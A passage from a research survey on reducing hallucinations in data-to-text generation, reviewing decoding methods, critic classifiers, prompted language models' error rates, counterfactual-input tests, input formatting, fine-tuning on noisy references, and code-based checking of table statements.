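| With confident decoding, threshold 0.5 | 79.4% | 38.7% | 97.0% | 19.3 |
| With confident decoding, threshold 0.8 | 84.8% | 38.7% | 89.6% | 18.7 |

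The method raised the copying network's faithfulness by seven points but slightly reduced its coverage. With the Transformer encoder, coverage held up, but the stricter threshold made more of the texts awkward. The raters accepted information from the reference text even if the table lacked it, so the true faithfulness rates are lower. In a separate evaluation, Filippova found the method's output 68% faithful, with the lowest coverage of the systems she compared.

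Confident decoding can lower coverage, as in the copying network's text about Frank Lino. Without this method, the network falsely described him as a criminal defense attorney. With it, the sentence gives his birth date and birthplace and then ends with "is an American", leaving out the false profession but putting no other description in its place.

Most of the improvement seems to come from training on shortened references. Without this training, reweighting words during writing raised the copying network's PARENT precision from 77.6 to 78.3 and slightly raised recall. The full method reached a precision of 79.5 but lowered recall from 42.1 to 40.6. Removing the reweighting from the full method hardly changed its precision. Because reweighting alone did not lower recall, the loss of coverage comes from the training.

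### Tracking which facts the text has mentioned

Juraska and Walker don't change training at all. Their method, SEA-GUIDE, reads the attention weights of a fine-tuned T5 or BART model while it writes and keeps a record of which attributes the text has expressed. These networks have several layers of attention, and the method uses different layers to detect three patterns:

- Just after the network copies a value word for word, the lowest layer puts a very high weight on it. A weight above 0.9 counts as a definite mention.
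- Just before the network paraphrases a value, for example by writing "distasteful" for a rating of "poor", the average weight over the lower half of the layers rises. A value above 0.4 for the small T5 model, or 0.3 for BART, counts as a probable mention.
- When the network is about to end the text, it often attends to an attribute that it considered but never expressed. An average weight above 0.1 over all layers at this point cancels a probable mention.

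Beam search produces ten candidate texts, and the method picks the one with the fewest missing or wrong attributes. If several candidates tie, it picks the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. The results below are for the small T5 model on ViGGO (descriptions of video games), E2E and MultiWOZ (replies in service dialogues). The error rate here counts missing, wrong and repeated values, but not added ones.

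| Dataset | Beam search alone | Choice by attention | Choice by handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | 0.95% | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| E2E | 2.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| MultiWOZ | 1.06% | 0.60% | 0.41% |

The method nearly eliminates errors on E2E, where most errors are omissions, and performs almost as well as rules that took dozens of hours to write. BLEU stayed the same or rose slightly, so fluency does not appear to have suffered. The method takes only 11–18% more time on a graphics processor than choosing by rules.

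The method's main weakness is yes-or-no attributes. The source data for the game RollerCoaster Tycoon lists a Linux release, but the model wrote that the game was not available on Linux, and the method missed the error. The network apparently gives little attention to whether such a value is "yes" or "no".

Juraska and Walker state that their method does not cover arbitrary hallucinations. It uses attention to detect source attributes that are missing from the text, but an invented fact has no corresponding attribute in the source. The method also assumes that a good text mentions everything in the source. On WikiBio or RotoWire, choosing the candidate with the fewest missing facts would favour texts that list as much of the table as possible.

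### A critic that reweights the next word

Checking for additions requires a judge of the text itself. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, train a separate classifier, the critic, to estimate whether an unfinished text still matches the source. With $c$ for the event that it matches, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},X,c)\;\propto\;P(c\mid y_{1:t},X)\;P(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1},X)$$

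The second factor is the generator's ordinary prediction. Lango and Dušek raise the critic's factor to a power $\lambda$, which they set to 0.25 for WebNLG. They increase $\lambda$ gradually over the first five words, since the critic is unreliable when it has little text to judge. At each step, the critic scores only the generator's five most probable words, because scoring the whole vocabulary would be too slow.

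Suppose the generator has written that Flaherty married Frances Hubbard. It gives a probability of 0.5 to "in", which would begin a wedding date, and 0.4 to a full stop. The critic gives these a 0.2 and 0.9 chance of matching the source. The products are $0.5\times0.2^{0.25}=0.33$ and $0.4\times0.9^{0.25}=0.39$, so the sentence ends without a date. But the critic can't block every unsupported word, because even a 0.01 chance of matching the source only reduces a word's probability to about a third.

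The critic trains on the same pairs as the generator. Every beginning of a reference text is a positive example. The simplest version creates negative examples by replacing the last word of a beginning with a random word from another text, so "The A-Rosa Luna" becomes "The A-Rosa operated". Another version replaces whole sentences.

Five experts annotated the outputs of a BART model for 100 WebNLG sources, with and without the critics:

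| Generator | Unsupported facts | Omissions | Not fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Critic trained on random words | 30% | 20% | 17% |
| Critic trained on random words and sentences | 29% | 27% | 11% |
| Critic trained on the generator's own likely words | 37% | 26% | 21% |

The two critics trained on random replacements cut the share of texts with unsupported facts by about a quarter, but with only 100 texts, a drop of ten points could be partly due to chance. Both also scored higher on an entailment check of the full test set, though the improvement was statistically significant only for the critic that also trained on whole sentences (84.1% to 86.8%). The critic trained on random words helped more with complex sources, reducing unsupported facts by 20 points where the source had at least five triples.

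Coverage and fluency did not drop much, and both improved with the critic trained on random words. The main drawback is slower generation, because the critic has to run on five candidate words at every step. The method also can't prevent an error if all five candidates are wrong.

Detecting artificial errors was much easier than preventing real ones. The critic trained on random words classified 97% of its validation examples correctly, yet 30% of the texts written with its help still contained unsupported facts. Random words often look out of place, unlike a generator's invented facts, which usually fit the sentence well. Training on the generator's own likely words was meant to provide harder examples, but it helped less, possibly because some of those words were acceptable alternatives that the training labelled as errors.

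WebNLG's writers worked from the facts, so nearly all of the critic's positive examples match their sources. Lango and Dušek warn that the method may work less well with noisy training data. In WikiBio, a reference text that calls someone "american" without support from the table would be a positive example. A critic trained on many such pairs would learn to classify as supported the same common additions that the generator learns to make.

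## Large language models given structured data

A large language model can describe an infobox without being trained on pairs of infoboxes and reference texts. The user puts the data and an instruction in a prompt, sometimes with a few examples. Noisy pairs therefore matter less directly than they did for earlier generators, because no reference text trains the model to write "american" for a table that lists no nationality. But the model's pretraining text includes many biographies, and the model has learned facts about many of the people, places and products in its input. It processes the data in the prompt as part of the preceding text, so nothing in the calculation of the next word separates the data from those learned facts.

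### What a prompted model adds

The first two examples below come from the annotation guide in Kasner and Dušek (2024), *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*. The other two are made up.

| Origin | Data | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | A phone's name, colours and display size | The phone is "produced in Finland" |
| Comment | The same | "The data seem to provide only partial information about the phone" |
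| Faulty inference | 12, 14 and 11 degrees on three days | It will get steadily warmer |
| Guess at missing context | A wind speed of 5, with no unit | A wind of 5 km/h, when the unit was metres per second |

A model can also replace a value in the data with a fact it recalls. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 4 Scout data that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. The model wrote 1620, although it had been instructed to use only the input and keep every value exactly. The year 1620 is historically correct but contradicts the source, so checking the text against an encyclopedia would not catch the error. When the data dated the release of an album by the singer Karel Kryl to 1848, the model rejected the date because it was earlier than Kryl's birth.

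Inferences are harder to classify. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, trained a network on Spanish weather reports. From a table of showers and weak showers, it generated a forecast of showers "accompanied by hail". A meteorologist rated the addition acceptable because widespread rain brings a chance of hail in some places. Yet hail is one of the 20 conditions the tables can list, and this table did not list it anywhere, so the forecast presented hail as expected when it was only possible.

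Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, separate faulty inferences from outside facts. They had four models write 20 statements about each of 100 small tables, on subjects such as health care, household finance and sport, using words like "all", "most" and "no". These words have exact conditions. If $R$ is the set of people over 70 in a table, and $S$ is the set of people who are retired or self-employed, then "most people over 70 are self-employed or retired" is true when

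$$|R\cap S| > \tfrac12\,|R|$$

If the table lists eight people over 70 and four of them belong to $S$, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false, even though every term in it comes from the table.

In the results below, "grounded" means that a statement refers only to variables and values in the table. A program checked whether each statement was true, and people checked the statements for 30 tables per model.

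| Model | Grounded | True, by program | True, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 49% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 96% | 87% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.5% | 94% | 97% |

Almost every statement kept to the table, but many were false. Keeping to the table was easy in this test because another model had generated the tables, so the models being tested had no remembered facts about the patients and households to add. The truth rates are more informative. GPT-OSS 20B had a higher truth rate than a Llama model with more than three times as many parameters, possibly because the GPT-OSS models reason before they answer. The two families also differ in age and training, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

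### Error rates from 2024 to 2026

Kasner and Dušek provide a baseline for the models of 2023. They collected fresh data for 500 test inputs, since models may have read the published test sets during pretraining. The tasks were five-day weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health statistics, and short descriptions of Wikidata entries. The prompt told each model not to add any extra information. Crowd workers then marked errors in the outputs:

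| Model | Any error | Contradiction | Uncheckable fact | Errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.6% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2% | 53.6% | 49.6% | 3.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 75.6% | 46.8% | 42.2% | 2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 38.0% | 28.8% | 1.4 |

The type of error depended on the data. The Wikidata descriptions averaged 1.01 uncheckable facts and only 0.11 contradictions per text. A few simple facts are easy to get right, but they make a short text, and the models added material to lengthen it. The weather forecasts averaged more than eight errors each, and over 90% contained at least one. A forecast has to condense a long series of numbers, which gives a model many chances to misread them.

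These rates are approximate. When two workers marked the same texts, their word-by-word marks had a correlation of only 0.36, though they agreed much better on which kinds of data caused the most errors (0.85).

In the 2025 study by Kasner and colleagues, crowd workers marked errors in 71% of the texts. The workers also marked faults of style, and two of the four generators were very small (Gemma 2 2B and Phi 3.5 3.8B, alongside GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B), so the result is weak evidence of a lack of progress since 2024. Errors still appear to have been common in free-form descriptions of complex data. *FreshTab* (2025) extends the use of fresh data to a benchmark of tables.

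Results from autumn 2026 are much better, at least for short inputs. Kochelka and colleagues had nine openly available models describe sets of one to nine triples in four languages. A language-model judge, Kimi K3, found unsupported information in 0.6–0.7% of the outputs of the two largest models, Qwen3.5 122B and GPT-OSS 120B. The rate was 1.3–2.4% for the medium-sized models and 3.6–12.8% for the small ones. Within each range, the rate varied with whether a model had classified its input as true, false or fictional.

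*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* reports a human evaluation of WebNLG outputs. Prompted Nemotron-3-Ultra added unsupported elaborations to 9 of 110 texts. Fine-tuned T5-Large did so in only 3, but it more often corrupted names or dropped facts.

The manual rate for Nemotron is about 8%, more than ten times the 0.6–0.7% measured for the large models with Kimi K3 as the judge. The studies used different models and data, but the judges are probably part of the reason, since the two in the WebNLG study missed almost all of Nemotron's errors. Kimi K3's overall faithfulness scores agreed fairly well with human scores (a weighted kappa of 0.71), but this does not show that it reliably detects a plausible extra clause. The 0.6–0.7% is therefore better read as a lower limit.

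The judges counted fewer contradicted or omitted triples in the prompted models' output than in the fine-tuned models', and the prompted models' errors increased more slowly as the number of triples grew. The prompted models still scored lower on BLEU, which measures word overlap with reference texts, because fine-tuning teaches a model the phrasing of those texts. On one of the three benchmarks, the fine-tuned T5-Large scored 58.6 BLEU, compared with 53.7 for Gemma 4 31B and 51.9 for GPT-5 mini.

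None of these 2026 results covers a long report on a box score or a week of measurements. Performance on a handful of triples is weak evidence of how well a model would write a basketball report, where it has to choose among hundreds of records and compare them. The WebNLG study also ran its models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they could not check their wording before answering.

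### When the data contradict the model's memory

When the input data are true, a model can produce the same sentence by copying the data or by recalling the fact from memory. Changing the data makes it possible to tell which the model did. In the GEM 2024 shared task, a competition for data-to-text systems, the organisers took factual triples, such as one giving Barack Obama's birth year as 1961, and made two further versions. The counterfactual version swaps entities for others of the same type, so that Lady Gaga was born in 1961. The fictional version uses invented entities, such as "Wonyer Lator", born in 4397. A model's memorised facts conflict with the counterfactual data and don't cover the fictional entities.

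Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, report the results. Crowd workers rated how far each English text contained only information from the data, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| System | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST (rules and Mixtral 8x7B) | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo (rules and Mistral 7B) | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
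| DCU-NLG-PBN (Mistral 7B) | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb (rules only) | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU CompLing (Llama 2 7B) | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| DCU-NLG-Small (rules and a small T5) | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

Every system with a neural component lost between 0.28 and 0.57 points on counterfactual data, while RDFpyrealb, which uses only rules, lost 0.08. RDFpyrealb serves as a control, because if the workers had marked texts down merely because the claims looked false, its score should have dropped by a similar amount.

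The drop is not necessarily due to memory, since unusual combinations of names and values may also be harder to put into words. SaarLST fits the memory explanation well, because its score recovered on fictional data. But DipInfo-UniTo and OSU CompLing did even worse on fictional data than on counterfactual data, and no model can remember fictional entities such as Wonyer Lator. DCU-NLG-Small had the largest drop, although its neural part is a T5 model with only 0.2 billion parameters that rewords sentences produced by rules. A model that small probably knows little about most of the entities.

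Kochelka and colleagues ran a larger test with newer models. They made triples from questions about Czech and Slovak topics, then created counterfactual and fictional versions in the same way. The judge scored faithfulness from 1 to 5.

| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |

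Across all models, counterfactual data lowered the score by only 0.05, or about 1% of the scale, and even that drop may come from the judge, Kimi K3. On 648 outputs that people also scored, Kimi K3's scores were higher than the human scores by 0.35 points for factual inputs but by only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. This 0.19-point difference is nearly four times the measured drop. With a weaker judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the drop was 0.18, which by itself would have looked like solid evidence that models resist false data.

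One objection to the test is that models often haven't learned local facts, and the data can't contradict a fact the model never learned. Even the best model was right only 54% of the time when classifying inputs as factual, counterfactual or fictional, compared with 33% for guessing. Kochelka and colleagues therefore also grouped the outputs by how the model classified the input. Large models scored 4.94 on inputs they classified as factual and 4.92 on those they classified as counterfactual. Medium-sized models scored slightly higher on the inputs they classified as counterfactual (4.80 compared with 4.72). Only the small models did clearly worse on those inputs (3.44 compared with 3.88).

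Scores for the GEM systems (excluding the purely rule-based one) fell on implausible data by an average of about 7% of the rating scale. Newer models probably explain some of the improvement, but the raters differ too. The GEM drop was smaller when language models did the rating than when people did (0.20 points instead of 0.55 for SaarLST). A large current model thus seems to follow implausible data nearly as well as plausible data, with occasional exceptions like the Battle of White Mountain. These exceptions matter most where a correct record contradicts a common belief.

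### When something is missing from the input

A model may have to guess because the input lacks something that every reader would need. In *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) studied a dataset of charts whose standard input format left out the title. One chart shows how many US drivers experienced or committed various kinds of road rage in 2015. Without the title, the input would still contain the percentages and labels, but not the country, year or subject of the survey, which a summary normally gives first.

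They fine-tuned T5 with and without the title. The last two columns come from NUBIA, a trained metric that estimates how much a text agrees with or contradicts what it should convey.

| Input | BLEU | Agreement | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format, no title | 26.1 | 5.5% | 67.8% |
| Original format with title | 31.0 | 24.8% | 23.5% |
| New, less repetitive format with title | 33.9 | 33.2% | 22.3% |

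Adding one line to the input cut the estimated contradictions by about two thirds, with the same network and charts. T5 is far weaker than current models, so the size of the effect may differ for them, but the cause should still apply because a more capable model can't read a missing title either. It can leave the subject vague or ask for it, but an instruction to write a complete summary makes it more likely to guess.

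The layout of the data also matters. A larger version of the dataset listed all the values first and then all the labels, and a T5 model trained on it wrote that 4% of drivers had been "on the receiving end of a rude gesture". The correct figure is 53%, and 4% is the share of drivers who left their vehicle to confront someone. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues put each value next to its label, which raised BLEU from 37.6 to 39.8 but reduced estimated contradictions only from 23.9% to 21.3%.

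Kasner and Dušek found that prompted models similarly tended to guess units when the data gave none. Celsius is usually a safe guess, because a summer forecast of 25 degrees Fahrenheit would look absurd, but a wind speed could plausibly be in kilometres per hour or metres per second. The researchers added units to all the data before their main test.

### Fine-tuning brings the noisy pairs back

A pretrained model is protected from noisy pairs only until someone fine-tunes it on them. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues showed this with Autochart, a chart dataset with handcrafted summaries that contain no unsupported content. They used GPT-2 to write an extra sentence for each summary and inserted it at a random place. T5 fine-tuned on the clean summaries produced no unsupported content in 50 outputs, while T5 fine-tuned on the noisy ones produced some in 27 of 50.

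This is strong causal evidence because the researchers added the noise themselves. The inserted sentences all differed, so T5 learned to add a sentence but not what to put in it, as with the dates in "from YEAR to YEAR". It also learned to repeat itself, which it did in 43 of the 50 outputs.

In the real chart data, 20 of 50 reference summaries contained ungrounded information. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues filtered these references with an entailment model, which scored each sentence against the chart data and removed those that scored 0.3 or less. They then fine-tuned T5 again. In a manual check of 50 charts, the number of outputs with unsupported content fell from 18 to 4. A survey of 25 people also supports the improvement:

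| Training summaries | Values correct | Outside information | Informativeness (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 38% | 3.80 |
| Filtered | 76% | 17% | 3.60 |

The drop in informativeness was not statistically significant, but 28% of the summaries from the filtered version were only one sentence long. As with deleting words from WikiBio references, one drawback of reducing additions is shorter text. The filter was also fairly crude, handling only 69 of 100 summaries correctly.

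The effect of training a large language model on an unsupported fact should also depend on whether the model has already learned that fact. Suppose a reference text gives Flaherty's wedding year, 1914, but the infobox does not. A model that has learned the year might give it a probability of 0.6, which adds 0.5 to the loss, while one that hasn't might give it 0.02, which adds 3.9 (both probabilities are invented). Training the first model reinforces a tendency to add learned facts. The second model gets a much stronger push, towards stating a specific year without any basis. This is worse because the tendency carries over to people about whom the model has learned nothing. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* filters instruction-tuning data because of this risk.

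Facts unfamiliar to the model should do less harm when the source contains them, because the model can then reduce the loss by copying, for example, a year from the infobox, which is what fine-tuning should teach. In data-to-text work, the danger therefore comes from facts that are both unknown to the model and missing from the source. A dataset about obscure people can still be safe if its texts match its data.

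Fine-tuning on clean references doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) fine-tuned two kinds of model on ToTTo: ordinary models, which write one word after another, and diffusion models, which refine many words in parallel. It used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning brought the outputs closer to the reference texts without necessarily reducing factual errors. In a manually checked sample, the models substituted wrong names or other entities more often than before fine-tuning. ToTTo's annotators had removed most of the unsupported content from the references, so noise is not an obvious explanation. The models may have learned the typical form of a ToTTo sentence faster than they learned which cell belongs in each position.

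### Instructions and examples

Telling a model to follow the data is the easiest remedy, but the evidence that it works is weak. Kasner and Dušek instructed models to include only facts derivable from the input and emphasised accuracy during development, but errors were still frequent. Kochelka and colleagues tested a stronger instruction to treat every triple as authoritative and not to correct, hedge or refuse. The average faithfulness score changed by −0.01. The score stayed the same in 88% of cases, and almost half of the outputs were identical word for word.

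The null result is easy to explain for the large models, which were already scoring above 4.9 out of 5. It is less reassuring for the small models, whose typical errors included answering in the wrong language and copying the triples unchanged. An instruction about trusting the data doesn't address these errors.

Examples in the prompt can help with style but may also introduce unsupported content. Kasner and Dušek's inputs were too long to include a complete example, so they tried showing an example text without its data. The models then copied names from it into descriptions of other data. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* avoids this by including the example's triples, and picks examples whose data resemble the input. Choosing a more varied set of examples improved the scores only slightly, and matching them by number of triples did not help.

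### Selecting the data first

Selecting content before writing is as useful for a prompted model as for a trained planner, since the model may mention anything in its input. Kasner and Dušek noticed that their models often reported identifiers, timestamps and file names, so they removed such fields by hand before the main test. They based this rule of thumb on reading outputs and didn't measure its effect. Error rates were still high after the removal, as the table above shows. Removing irrelevant fields prevents a model from reporting them, but it doesn't stop the model from adding facts or misreading the fields that remain.

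The GEM results show what can happen when a system settles the content first and then has a model improve the wording. RDFpyrealb and DCU-NLG-Small both produce sentences from handwritten grammars, and DCU-NLG-Small then passes them to a small T5 model for paraphrasing. Averaged over all the English data, people gave these scores out of 7:

| System | No additions | No omissions | Grammar | Fluency |
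|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDFpyrealb (rules only) | 5.24 | 5.57 | 4.44 | 4.60 |
| DCU-NLG-Small (rules, then paraphrase) | 4.31 | 4.47 | 5.09 | 5.07 |

The paraphrased texts read better but scored about a point lower on both measures of accuracy. The grammars differ, so the rules may explain some of the gap. Still, a careless rewrite can introduce errors into correct content. SaarLST, which combines rules with the much larger Mixtral model, scored best on all four measures, so the problem is probably the small paraphraser, not the two-step design.

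### Citing cells and checking statements

A model can also cite the table cell behind each claim. This makes recalled facts easy to spot because the table has no cell for them. For example, no cell in Flaherty's infobox contains 1914. Citations help much less with faulty inferences. A model could cite all the right rows for "most people over 70 are retired" and still have counted wrongly. In Eida and colleagues' results, practically all of Llama 3.1 70B's statements referred only to content in the table, but people judged a quarter of them false. Each citation therefore needs a check that the cited cells support the claim.

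Eida and colleagues automate such a check. The model receives the column names and its own statements, but not the values in the table, and writes a short Python function for each statement. A program then runs the functions on the table. For a statement that all patients have a systolic blood pressure between 112 and 156, the function looks for any row outside that range. Because the model can't see the values, it can't adjust the function to make a particular statement pass.

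Across 2,400 statements, the program agreed with people 91% of the time. It rejected 172 statements that people considered true and accepted 39 that they considered false. These counts allow an estimate of what would happen if a system published only the statements that passed:

| | All statements | Statements that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,400 | about 1,790 |
| True, according to people | 80% | 98% |

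The filter, which needs no reference text or human labels, would remove over nine tenths of the false statements and about 9% of the true ones. Its quality depends on the model that writes the code. Agreement with human judgments was 97.5% for GPT-OSS 120B but 80% for Llama 3.1 8B, whose functions sometimes treated "most" as "all" or reported zero violations and then returned "false". For each model, between 5 and 22 of the 100 tables were also excluded because the model did not finish its statements or its code did not run.

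The method suits claims that a query can check, such as counts, comparisons and ranges, but is less suitable for descriptions like "a difficult night for the visitors". Filtering also shortens the text, and a system can lower its error count by writing less. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* therefore has two language models check content coverage in addition to its error counts.

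For claims that code can't test, the usual alternative is for a second language model to criticise the draft and the first to revise it. The revision is limited by what the critic catches. A critic like the two judges in the WebNLG study would catch many of the garbled names and dropped facts in an older fine-tuned network's text, but it would miss nearly all of Nemotron's elaborations.
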